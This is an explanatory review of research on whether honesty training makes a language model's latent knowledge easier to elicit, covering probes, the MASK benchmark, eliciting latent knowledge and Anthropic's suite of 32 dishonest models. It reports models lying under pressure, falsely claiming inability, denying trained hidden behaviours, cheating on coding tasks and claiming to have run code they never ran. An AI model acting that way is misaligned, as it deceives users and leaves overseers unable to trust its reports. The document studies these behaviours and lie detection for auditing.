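# Whether honesty training makes a language model's latent knowledge easier to elicit

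## What the question means and how an answer could be measured

Large language models sometimes give a wrong or evasive answer even when their internal computations contain information about the right one. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model represents internally, or would use under another prompt, but does not state when asked in the ordinary way. Honesty training changes a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, using examples or rewards that favour stating what the model represents as true and admitting errors or ignorance. Researchers disagree about whether this training also makes latent knowledge easier to elicit, partly because they measure different things.

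In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so the correct answer is "Volvo Buses", though they also accepted "Volvo". BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. But a simple classifier that used the model's internal state for each candidate answer scored "Volvo Buses" highest, at 0.465, followed by "Volvo" at 0.080, with all four wrong candidates lower.

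### Outputs, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token it could write next, and converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The stated answer is what the model writes in reply, and it depends on these probabilities and on how the software uses them to pick tokens.

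The same model can give several verdicts on one question. When Gekhman and colleagues showed Gemma each candidate answer and asked whether it was correct, the model gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Asking differently recovered part of the knowledge that the ordinary question had missed, without access to the model's activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct. The usual kind is linear:

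score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

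To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record h, and adjust w and b until correct answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0, leaving the model itself unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues used about 2,000 training questions, mostly ones that Gemma already answered correctly. They used the model's correct answer as the positive example and sampled more answers until they got a wrong one to use as the negative. They trained a probe at every layer, picked the best layer on about 200 other questions, and tested it on roughly 1,700 more.

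That last separation matters because a probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can easily fit quirks of its training set. To guard against this, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested their probe on types of problem it had not been trained on. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid. The arguments had 30 different structures. The researchers trained the probe on 29 and tested it on the one left out, and did this 30 times. The model answered YES every time, but the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

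They then checked how much of this information could be recovered without a probe. Word overlap between premises and conclusion alone reached 0.76. The model's logit margin (the logit for YES minus the logit for NO) reached 0.89. The margin was positive on every trial, which is why the model always wrote YES, but it tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Using a higher cut-off for YES increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore already in the output logits, and a probe result is hard to interpret without that comparison. Critics also doubt that a high probe score shows knowledge, since activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

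### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

A statement is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the model believes. Measuring honesty therefore requires a working definition of belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release for a client with something to hide, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy when the belief contradicts the facts.

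The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" for a client is accurate but dishonest, while a model that says 9% both times is honest but wrong. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so a test that only checks facts would have shown the larger models improving and missed the decline in honesty.

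By this definition, Gemma's answer about the Volvo looks like an honest mistake, because it favours BMW even when nobody is pressing it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, define honesty more broadly, as the ability to recognise what one knows and does not know (self-knowledge) and to put that knowledge faithfully into words (self-expression). By their definition, a model that represents the right company but names the wrong one has failed at honesty, whatever the cause. Whether honesty training should help with such cases depends partly on which definition its designers used.

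In practice the term covers three kinds of training:

- Generic honest answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, trained models on conversations in which the instructions encourage deception and the assistant answers honestly anyway.
- Admitting errors. In another of their datasets the assistant has already deceived the user, and the training example is its confession in the next turn.
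- Saying "I don't know". Developers sort questions by whether the model can answer them, for instance by sampling several answers to each and counting how many are right, and then train the model to decline the ones it usually gets wrong.

Only the last of these teaches a model to say less, which complicates any measure that counts correct answers.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Elicitation means any method of getting a model to state or reveal what it knows. The best-known statement of why this could be hard is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond and a model that predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the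 model must somehow represent the tampering. The problem is to train it to report such facts when no human can check the answer. Training on easy cases, where humans know the answer, may not solve this problem, because a "direct translator" that reports what the model represents would give the same answers there as a "human simulator" that reports what a human observer would conclude. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

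The Volvo question is much easier than that because anyone can look up who makes the bus. Nearly all experiments on honesty training use questions like this, with known answers, because researchers can't score the results without them.

### Two meanings of "easier to elicit"

Honesty training could make latent knowledge easier to elicit in the sense that the model's answers contain more of it. It could also make the knowledge easier to read with outside tools, so that a probe detects it in cases it used to miss. Only the change in answers directly benefits users, but an auditor with access to the activations might care more about the probe.

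Training a model to be less honest can make it easier for a probe to distinguish honest from dishonest conditions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes five models that researchers deliberately trained on wrong answers. Before this training, the best probes distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC between 0.725 and 0.838. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.162 to 0.275 higher. According to the paper, the probes may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning itself, so the rise does not show that a representation of honesty grew stronger.

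### Counting before and after

Suppose researchers have 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. A probe scores all four options and its top choice is right on 800 questions. The model, choosing from the same four, is right on 500. The stated-versus-probed gap is 300 questions, or 30 percentage points. After honesty training the stated answers are right on 650 and the probe still on 800. The gap has shrunk to 150, so training has recovered half of it:

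recovered share = (stated after − stated before) / (probe before − stated before) = (650 − 500) / (800 − 500) = 0.5

This reading depends on the probe's score staying where it was. The table sets the example beside two others with equally invented numbers.

| What happened | Stated answers right | Probe right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states more of what the probe could read | 500 → 650 | 800 → 800 | 300 → 150 |
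| The probe gets worse and the answers stay the same | 500 → 500 | 800 → 650 | 300 → 150 |
| Training teaches new facts | 500 → 650 | 800 → 950 | 300 → 300 |

A study needs to report both the probe's score and the score for the model's stated answers, before and after training. The gap between the two would shrink just as much if the probe had only got worse, and the model would give the same 150 extra correct answers if it had learned new facts.

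A frozen probe, which researchers fit before fine-tuning and then apply unchanged, can score lower afterwards because the model has lost the information or because the information now lies along a different direction. A refit probe, which they fit again on the trained model, can still find the information if only its direction has changed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff, cites a case in which such training rotated the probe's direction but left the refit probe as accurate as before. Researchers using only a frozen probe could mistake that rotation for lost knowledge.

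Totals also don't show which questions changed. Before training, the probe and the model might both get 450 of the 1,000 questions right and both get 150 wrong, with 350 that only the probe gets right and 50 that only the model gets right. If the 150 new correct answers come from the 350, training has plausibly brought out something the model already represented. If they come from the 150 that both got wrong, training has done something else, or the probe had missed something the model represented. In real models, the probe and the model rarely get exactly the same questions right. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), an early comparison of probes with ordinary questioning, found that combining the two sometimes gave better accuracy than either alone.

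Training a model to say "I don't know" can reduce its correct answers and widen the gap between those answers and its latent knowledge. Suppose the model now declines 300 of the 500 questions it used to get wrong, along with 40 that it used to get right. It makes far fewer false statements, and most people would call it more honest, but its correct answers have dropped from 500 to 460 and the gap has grown from 300 to 340. For this kind of training, researchers need to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

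Sampling error also makes the recovered share uncertain. If 200 answers changed from wrong to right and 50 changed from right to wrong, the net gain is 150, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 180. Even if the original gap is treated as exact, the recovered share could be anything from 40% to 60%.

### What a fair test needs

The training data should contain no facts that help with the test questions. Casademunt and colleagues tested their models on politically censored subjects but trained them on honesty examples about unrelated subjects, so the training could hardly have supplied the answers. Researchers who use a model that somebody else trained may still be able to inspect its training data. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with stated answers before and after the training that turns base models, which only predict text, into assistants. For one model,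 he searched all 939,344 training conversations for examples of the judgments he was testing.

A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is just as important, because almost any further training changes a model's tone, the length of its answers and its readiness to refuse. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment in which researchers trained mid-sized models on the models' own reasoning, using true reasoning in one version and plausible but false reasoning in the other. The two versions usually had nearly identical effects on later behaviour. If the researchers had run only the version with true reasoning, they might have credited its truth with effects that came from the fine-tuning. Laubrock's training study has a suitable design, because every run used the same 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added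 judgments. For honesty training, the equivalent would be to compare the model with a second one that had the same amount of training in the same format, but no training in honesty.

The probe and the model's answers also need to be scored on the same scale. By guessing, a probe that labels statements true or false gets half of them right, while a model that must write out a company's name gets almost none, so their raw accuracies can't be compared directly. Gekhman and colleagues solve this by pairing every right candidate answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one scores higher. The Volvo question has two right candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The model's output probability ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

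Laubrock instead converts the AUROC of both probe and answers into d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.92 about 2. Negative values mean that the answers order the cases backwards. For the answers, he calculates the AUROC from the difference in log probability between the two answer words, so a mere bias towards one word does not count against the model. This is fair to the model's ranking, but a user sees only the text, and the accuracy of the stated answers belongs beside it. He also puts the identical prompt to the model before and after training, and treats comparisons across prompt formats as confounded.

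Some experiments use a model organism, a model researchers have deliberately trained to show a known fault, such as lying on one subject. These experiments need evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that existing model organisms often fail this requirement. Such a model may have no latent knowledge to recover, so an elicitation method's failure on it is only weak evidence that the method doesn't work.

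Researchers who accept all of these controls can still expect different results. One view is that models withhold much of what they represent because earlier training taught them to, and that honesty training undoes this. Another is that most knowledge goes unstated because the model fails to recall it or to read it out correctly, so honesty training has little withholding to undo. A third is that honesty training teaches a model to produce whatever its graders accept as honest, which may differ from what the model represents.

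## The view that honesty training brings out knowledge a model withholds

A language model learns most of its facts from the vast body of text on which developers first train it. Later training turns it into an assistant and, on this view, mainly adds habits about what to say in which situation. A wrong or evasive answer can then come from those habits while the facts stay in place. In symbols, the answer to a question q in a context c is

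answer = π(K(q), c)

where K(q) is what the model represents about the question and π is its reporting policy, the rule that turns this into words. Teaching a model new facts changes K. Honesty training, if the view is right, changes π and leaves K almost as it was.

Experiments can test this view. If one policy governs when the model shares what it knows across many subjects, honesty examples about used cars should also make it more honest about politics, even though they contain no political facts. A modest number of examples should be enough, because the model only has to learn when to say what it already represents. A probe refit after training should be about as accurate as the original, while the accuracy of the model's stated answers should rise to match the probe's.

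### One store of knowledge, several reports

The simplest support for this view comes from models that report the same fact differently in different situations. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models of early 2025 scored well on standard truthfulness tests but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure, though nobody had trained them to lie for the experiment. If a model gives the right poverty rate when asked neutrally but the wrong one in a press release, the wrong answer can't be due to ignorance.

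Something similar happens with skills. *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 note on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, reports that when Claude models are given a harmful version of a task they can otherwise perform, they sometimes claim they can't do it rather than refusing. A habit of avoiding harmful requests would explain the false claim, since the models don't lack the knowledge to do the task.

Cooney and colleagues deliberately trained models whose reports differ from what they know. They made 13 of these model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One organism dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes or trophy-hunting tips. Each organism discusses its hidden behaviour openly in its chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before its reply, and then denies the behaviour when a user asks.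 So the same weights can produce a truthful report and, a few lines later, a false one. Because the researchers trained this mismatch into the models, the result shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary models.

In other experiments, a few training steps restored honest answers, and models trained to censor political subjects occasionally answer questions about them correctly. Both results would be expected if the models had kept the knowledge.

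### Anthropic's test on 32 dishonest models

The main evidence is *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025. They collected 32 dishonest models in five test settings. Three use models that researchers had explicitly trained to lie. In the other two, the models lie under pressure from the prompt. The team then compared ways of making the models answer honestly and ways of detecting their lies.

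The researchers gave the techniques no task-specific supervision. In a typical case, they first trained a model to lie about a fact. They then trained it to be honest using conversations unrelated to that fact, and counted how often it still lied about it. An auditor looking for an unknown secret would also have no labelled examples of it to train on. Because the honesty data doesn't cover the fact, a model that starts telling the truth about it can't have learned the fact from that data.

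The best training method was generic honesty fine-tuning, on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. An invented example in the same form would be a prompt that tells a car dealer's assistant never to mention accident damage, and that also contains the car's repair record. A customer asks whether the car has been in a collision. In the training answer, the assistant says that it was hit from behind and repaired. (Wang and colleagues later found that one data file they had released contained only dishonest answers. They corrected the link and do not believe that their experiments used the wrong file.)

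Fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. Adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it another 13 points, to 65%. The full 38-point gain is sometimes attributed to fine-tuning alone, as in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short online summary of the study. If the models knew the truth in every case, fine-tuning recovered 25 of the 73 missing points, or about a third, and fine-tuning with the prompts recovered about half.

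For lie detection, the team asked each model to classify its own statements as true or false. This method needs no training or access to activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-tuned model as the classifier raised the AUROC to 0.88. Out of 100 pairs of one true statement and one lie, the model without honesty tuning ranks the lie as more likely to be true in about 18 pairs, and the tuned model in about 12.

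The gain in AUROC is smaller than the gain in honesty, but it is better evidence in one respect. If honesty training made a model more inclined to admit to anything, its honesty rate on questions about a hidden habit it had denied would rise even if it had no idea whether it had the habit. Calling everything a lie doesn't raise a classifier's AUROC, which measures how reliably it scores lies higher than true statements.

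Several more elaborate methods did worse than plain prompting and fine-tuning:

- truth probes, trained on activations
- steering with an "honesty" direction
- fuzzing, which adds random noise inside the model in the hope of disrupting a lie
- fine-tuning a separate honest persona

The failure of the separate persona is a problem for the view. If a model has one store of knowledge and several reporting policies, researchers should be able to add an honest policy without changing the assistant's. Wang and colleagues tried this with a specially marked block of output that they trained only to be honest. They gave it a style unlike the assistant's, and in one version they also trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions. None of these versions did better than making the assistant more honest and then asking it to answer in the marked block. The block lied about the same things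 as the assistant, so the two shared a tendency to lie, though they may also have shared knowledge.

### The "truth serum" argument

Wang and colleagues motivate their work by imagining a "truth serum" for AI systems, a procedure that turns a model M into a version M_H that tells the truth as far as it knows it. Developers could release M_H in place of M. If the procedure had side effects, such as a refusal to take part in harmless fiction, they could keep M_H for internal use. They could question it about M's aims before releasing M, or show it M's work during training and use its verdict to help assign rewards.

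An honest copy of M, M_H, has an advantage over an outside examiner, who sees only what M writes. M_H starts from M's weights, so any information M used to produce a misleading answer should also be available to M_H. That includes information no human has, which is why the argument matters for eliciting latent knowledge.

The honest copy needn't be a second complete model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), researchers leave a weight matrix W alone and train a small correction to it:

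W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a square W with 5,000 rows, a correction of rank 32 has 2 × 5,000 × 32 = 320,000 adjustable numbers, about 1.3% of the 25 million in W. Developers can switch the correction on to question the model and off for ordinary use. In April 2026 Anthropic described adapters of this general kind, called introspection adapters, that make a model report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. They also work on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

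The argument can fail if honesty training changes more than the model's reporting. Suppose M cheats on programming tasks, and honesty training also makes M_H less inclined to cheat. M_H can then truthfully answer that it wouldn't cheat, and the auditor doesn't learn whether M would. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a related danger, that a model may learn to describe an assistant that no longer exists in it. To limit this, the researchers interleaved their training with steps that pulled the model's ordinary answers back towards those of the original model.

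The same study comes close to directly testing whether honesty training brings out knowledge a model withholds. Its researchers took transcripts from the original Qwen3.6-27B and asked various examiners whether the assistant in them had changed its ethical judgment to please the user, lied in a dangerous context, cheated on a coding task, or claimed to have run code that it never ran. One examiner was a copy of the model fine-tuned with Wang and colleagues' generic honesty method. Another was an "observer", a separate role inside the same model that the researchers trained to answer questions about the assistant accurately.

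| Who answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words | 0.796 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| The honesty-trained copy | 0.864 |
| The assistant, trained to answer questions about itself | 0.877 |
| The honesty-trained copy with an honest-persona prompt | 0.884 |
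| The separate observer role | 0.907 |

The honesty-trained copy puts about 14 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with 22 for the original assistant. It also does better than the more capable model that has only the transcript, as one would expect if it had access to information missing from the transcript. The strongest sign of such access comes from a control in which the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's training data. These reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to have needed the assistant's own weights to make good use of that data.

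The observer also did better than an assistant trained on comparable data to report on itself. So a second reporting role can work, at least when developers train it on questions about the assistant's behaviour whose answers they can check. Wang and colleagues gave their marked block a different task.

These scores come from the probabilities that each examiner gives to the possible answers, and a user who reads only the text would get less information. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a probability in words, it scored 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 after. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the change of format. Some of the test sets are also small, with 40 cases for cheating in code and 146 for lies in dangerous contexts. Without a copy that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, it's hard to say how much of the rise from 0.776 to 0.864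 comes from honesty in particular.

Training the observer also made every other method of examination work better, on average, on transcripts from the newly trained assistant. The assistant's latent knowledge thus became easier to elicit in the sense that matters to an auditor. But the improvement came from training in accurate self-description, and generic honesty data may not have the same effect.

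### How deep the lies go

Much of this evidence depends on models that researchers trained to lie, and such a model may say false things without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and Chughtai (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from honest mistakes and from saying something one knows to be false without meaning to deceive.

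Cooney and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to repeat the sentence by reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. In most of the seven families of publicly available model organisms they surveyed, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers had usually checked only that the behaviour appeared, which may well be enough for testing auditing methods, the purpose for which most of them had built the models.

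A model that says something false may sincerely believe it. *Believe It or Not*, an October 2025 study from Anthropic, found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents sometimes, but not always, implants a genuine belief. If training to lie changes K as well as π, there is less for honesty training to recover. If only 80% of the cases in Wang and colleagues' tests had a true belief behind them, fine-tuning would have recovered 25 of the 53 available points, or nearly half, and fine-tuning with prompts would have recovered 38, or about 72%. The honesty rates are the same in both calculations, so we can't use them to determine which is right.

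A model may lie by reflex, repeating one false sentence while otherwise behaving as if it knew better. Almost any change of wording might get around such a lie. The AUROC of 0.82 for plain self-classification suggests that many of the lies were like this, because models trained to lie could still identify their own lies when asked about them separately. A committed liar would have lied about that too. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* takes the study's findings to suggest that coherent strategic deception does not arise easily. That is reassuring about the models of 2025, but it also means that these tests provide little evidence about how honesty training would fare against a model whose lies are consistent with one another.

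A more basic doubt is whether a model has a single store of knowledge to report or withhold. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models judged 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. A truth probe's readings for these statements also moved towards "true". If the persona had changed only what the models said, the probe should have continued to mark the statements as false.

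The persona may have changed what the model represents as true. Or the probe may be detecting something closer to "true according to the current character", in which case the modern facts could still be stored somewhere else. Ghosh also removed the truth directions from the activations, which weakened the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. The answers evidently depend mostly on some other feature, so the formula with one K and one π is at best a simplification. The models did not lose the facts, since they reject nearly all of these falsehoods when they answer without the persona.

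### Why so many lies remain

After honesty fine-tuning, 48% of the answers in Wang and colleagues' tests were still not honest. Adding prompts reduced this to 35%. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* concludes that none of the methods looks like a real success. A model that answers honestly about two times in three would not be much use in an audit unless the auditor could tell which answers to trust.

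One of the study's authors argues that such training works only when the model would otherwise have been dishonest. The argument rests largely on another team's experiment, in which training a model to give honest reports changed almost nothing when its reports were already honest. For example, teaching a model to say that Paris is in France won't make it more honest about anything, because it already says so. This follows from the usual training loss, which is −log p for a correct token to which the model gives probability p. The gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, so it is only 0.01 when the model already gives the honest answer a probability of 0.99, but 0.95, or 95 times as large, when that probability is 0.05. The training data includes deceptive prompts to create cases where the model initially gives the honest answer a low probability.

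If this explanation is right, honesty training needs examples that resemble the hidden lie in the ways that matter for generalisation, and nobody knows in advance which ways those are. Generic data evidently resembles some lies closely enough but not others. The same author calls the study nowhere near definitive, and still expects that researchers can get a separate honest channel to work.

Later results suggest that a model has many local reporting habits, and that changing one may leave the others unchanged. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, training on true answers and training on false ones had matching effects when the models were tested on unrelated matters, including political censorship, flattery and lying under pressure. If the models had a general honesty policy, the two kinds of training should have moved it in opposite directions. However, one of the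 training tasks, guessing an author's sex, was narrow, and the model may have had little dishonesty to correct there.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the Anthropic study, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. General ability may therefore matter more for detecting lies than training on examples of lying does.

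## The view that most unstated knowledge is lost in recall or readout, not withheld

On this view, most of a model's unstated knowledge is lost through error rather than withheld. A model may name the wrong record label for a song, for example, without any tendency to hide such facts. In a recall failure, the model stores a fact but fails to retrieve it when a question calls for it. In a readout failure, it computes the right verdict but loses it in the last step, when it converts scores into words. Honesty training would then be the wrong remedy for most unstated knowledge, because the model isn't withholding it.

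Withholding should occur mainly on subjects, or under pressures, that earlier training taught the model to treat differently, and a neutral question should elicit the answer. Failures of recall and readout should also occur on harmless trivia. They should be most common for obscure facts and become rarer when the model gets a hint or extra computation, neither of which gives it a reason to be more honest.

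### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A model that picks the wrong answer may still have placed the right one a close second. The pairwise count from the Volvo question captures this. Gekhman and colleagues use it to define K, a model's knowledge of a question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

If the probe gives a higher K than the best score based on the model's outputs, they call the excess hidden knowledge.

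In this example, the question "Who wrote the novel *Shirley*?" has two correct answers, Charlotte Brontë and her pen name, Currer Bell, and three incorrect ones. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Brontë | No | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Charlotte Brontë | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Anne Brontë | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
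| Currer Bell | Yes | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By output probability, Charlotte Brontë ranks above Anne Brontë and Elizabeth Gaskell, and Currer Bell ranks above none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By probe score, Charlotte Brontë ranks above all three wrong answers and Currer Bell ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is (0.83 − 0.33)/0.33, or about 150%.

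The study's questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B gave 12.5%. Llama and Gemma are too similar in size for size alone to explain the fourfold difference between them, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

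In every setting, the output-based score that came closest to the probe was the probability the model assigned to "True" when it checked a given answer. Judging by their outputs alone, the models were therefore better at checking answers than at producing them.

For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Withholding is a poor explanation, since it's hard to see why training would teach a model to hide who published a song. Models trained to censor political subjects, by contrast, do sometimes answer correctly.

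These missing answers limit what better selection can achieve. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that training a model to be an assistant concentrates probability on one answer, or rewards fluent style over accuracy. In either case, training would cause the gap without making the model dishonest. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one phrasing of each question, although their definition of knowledge averages over paraphrases. The probe also scores only finished candidate answers, so it may detect something closer to recognizing a correct answer, as in a multiple-choice exam, than to having one ready.

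### A model that always answers YES

The small model that judged all 1,200 logical conclusions valid had a readout failure, which Villuri and colleagues traced to an offset in its logit margin. The model writes YES when the margin is above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Such an offset can ruin accuracy, but it doesn't affect the margin's AUROC, which depends only on whether valid conclusions get larger margins than invalid ones.

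The higher cut-off that raised accuracy to 81% was about 2.93. The researchers fitted it the same way as the probe, always testing it on an argument structure left out of the fit. Placing the cut-off at the median margin, which requires no labels, worked just as well because half the conclusions were valid.

Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the order of the margins changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.79). The examples contained no lesson about honesty, but an observer who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had become more honest, because it had stopped affirming more than half of the falsehoods put to it.

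Honesty training could have the same side effect. If the honest answer is "no" in about half of the training examples, a model with a bias towards "yes" may simply learn to say "no" more often. To rule this out, an ordinary fine-tuned comparison model would need training data with the same balance of answers.

The offset also explains much of why prompt wording matters. Across 90 combinations of five models with different phrasings, answer words and answer orders, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). How well the margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones varied far less than accuracy did.

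In larger models, little remained for the probe to add:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.010 and then 0.008. Some advantage remains, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly. The 8B model's free-form answers are worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

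Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnosis for any model whose answers look like guesses:

- Miscalibrated: the margin ranks the cases well, but nearly all margins fall on one side of the cut-off. Changing one number repairs the answers.
- Concealed: the probe ranks the cases well, but the margin's AUROC is near 0.5. Recovering the verdict requires access to activations.
- Absent: the probe and the margin both score poorly, so there is nothing for either method to recover.

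"Concealed" describes where the information is and implies no motive. Even if training never favoured hiding a verdict, a model could compute one that never reaches its output logits.

The researchers also checked that the method can return a null result. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the 0.6B model whether the ant ended at a given position. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the model had apparently failed to work out the answer. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model partly computed the answer and that its output reflected only some of that computation.

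One failure fits none of the three categories. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. No cut-off can fix that, because the model has mapped the letters to the wrong answers.

These results all come from synthetic English puzzles and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the smallest has the offset even as a base model. The probe's score also partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds, since it still reached 0.82 without the premises, compared with 0.96 with them.

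A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap in factual recall either. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Something else must be wrong with how those models score facts about buses and marriages. By Villuri and colleagues' definitions, some of that knowledge would count as at least partly concealed. The two studies share no models or questions, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from the models or from the kind of knowledge.

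*Cognitive Dissonance* classified such disagreements between model and probe in 2023, using two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though the paper does not claim that the model intends to deceive. In "heterogeneity", the two do well on different questions. Confident contradictions were rare in two of the three question sets, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

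In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers made GPT-2 XL's stated answers more accurate than a probe on the original model in two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. The fine-tuning may have taught the model the format of the task, but the result shows that stated answers can surpass a probe in accuracy without any training aimed at honesty.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

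Probes need access to activations, which the companies behind the most capable models rarely give. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's answers in different contexts. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

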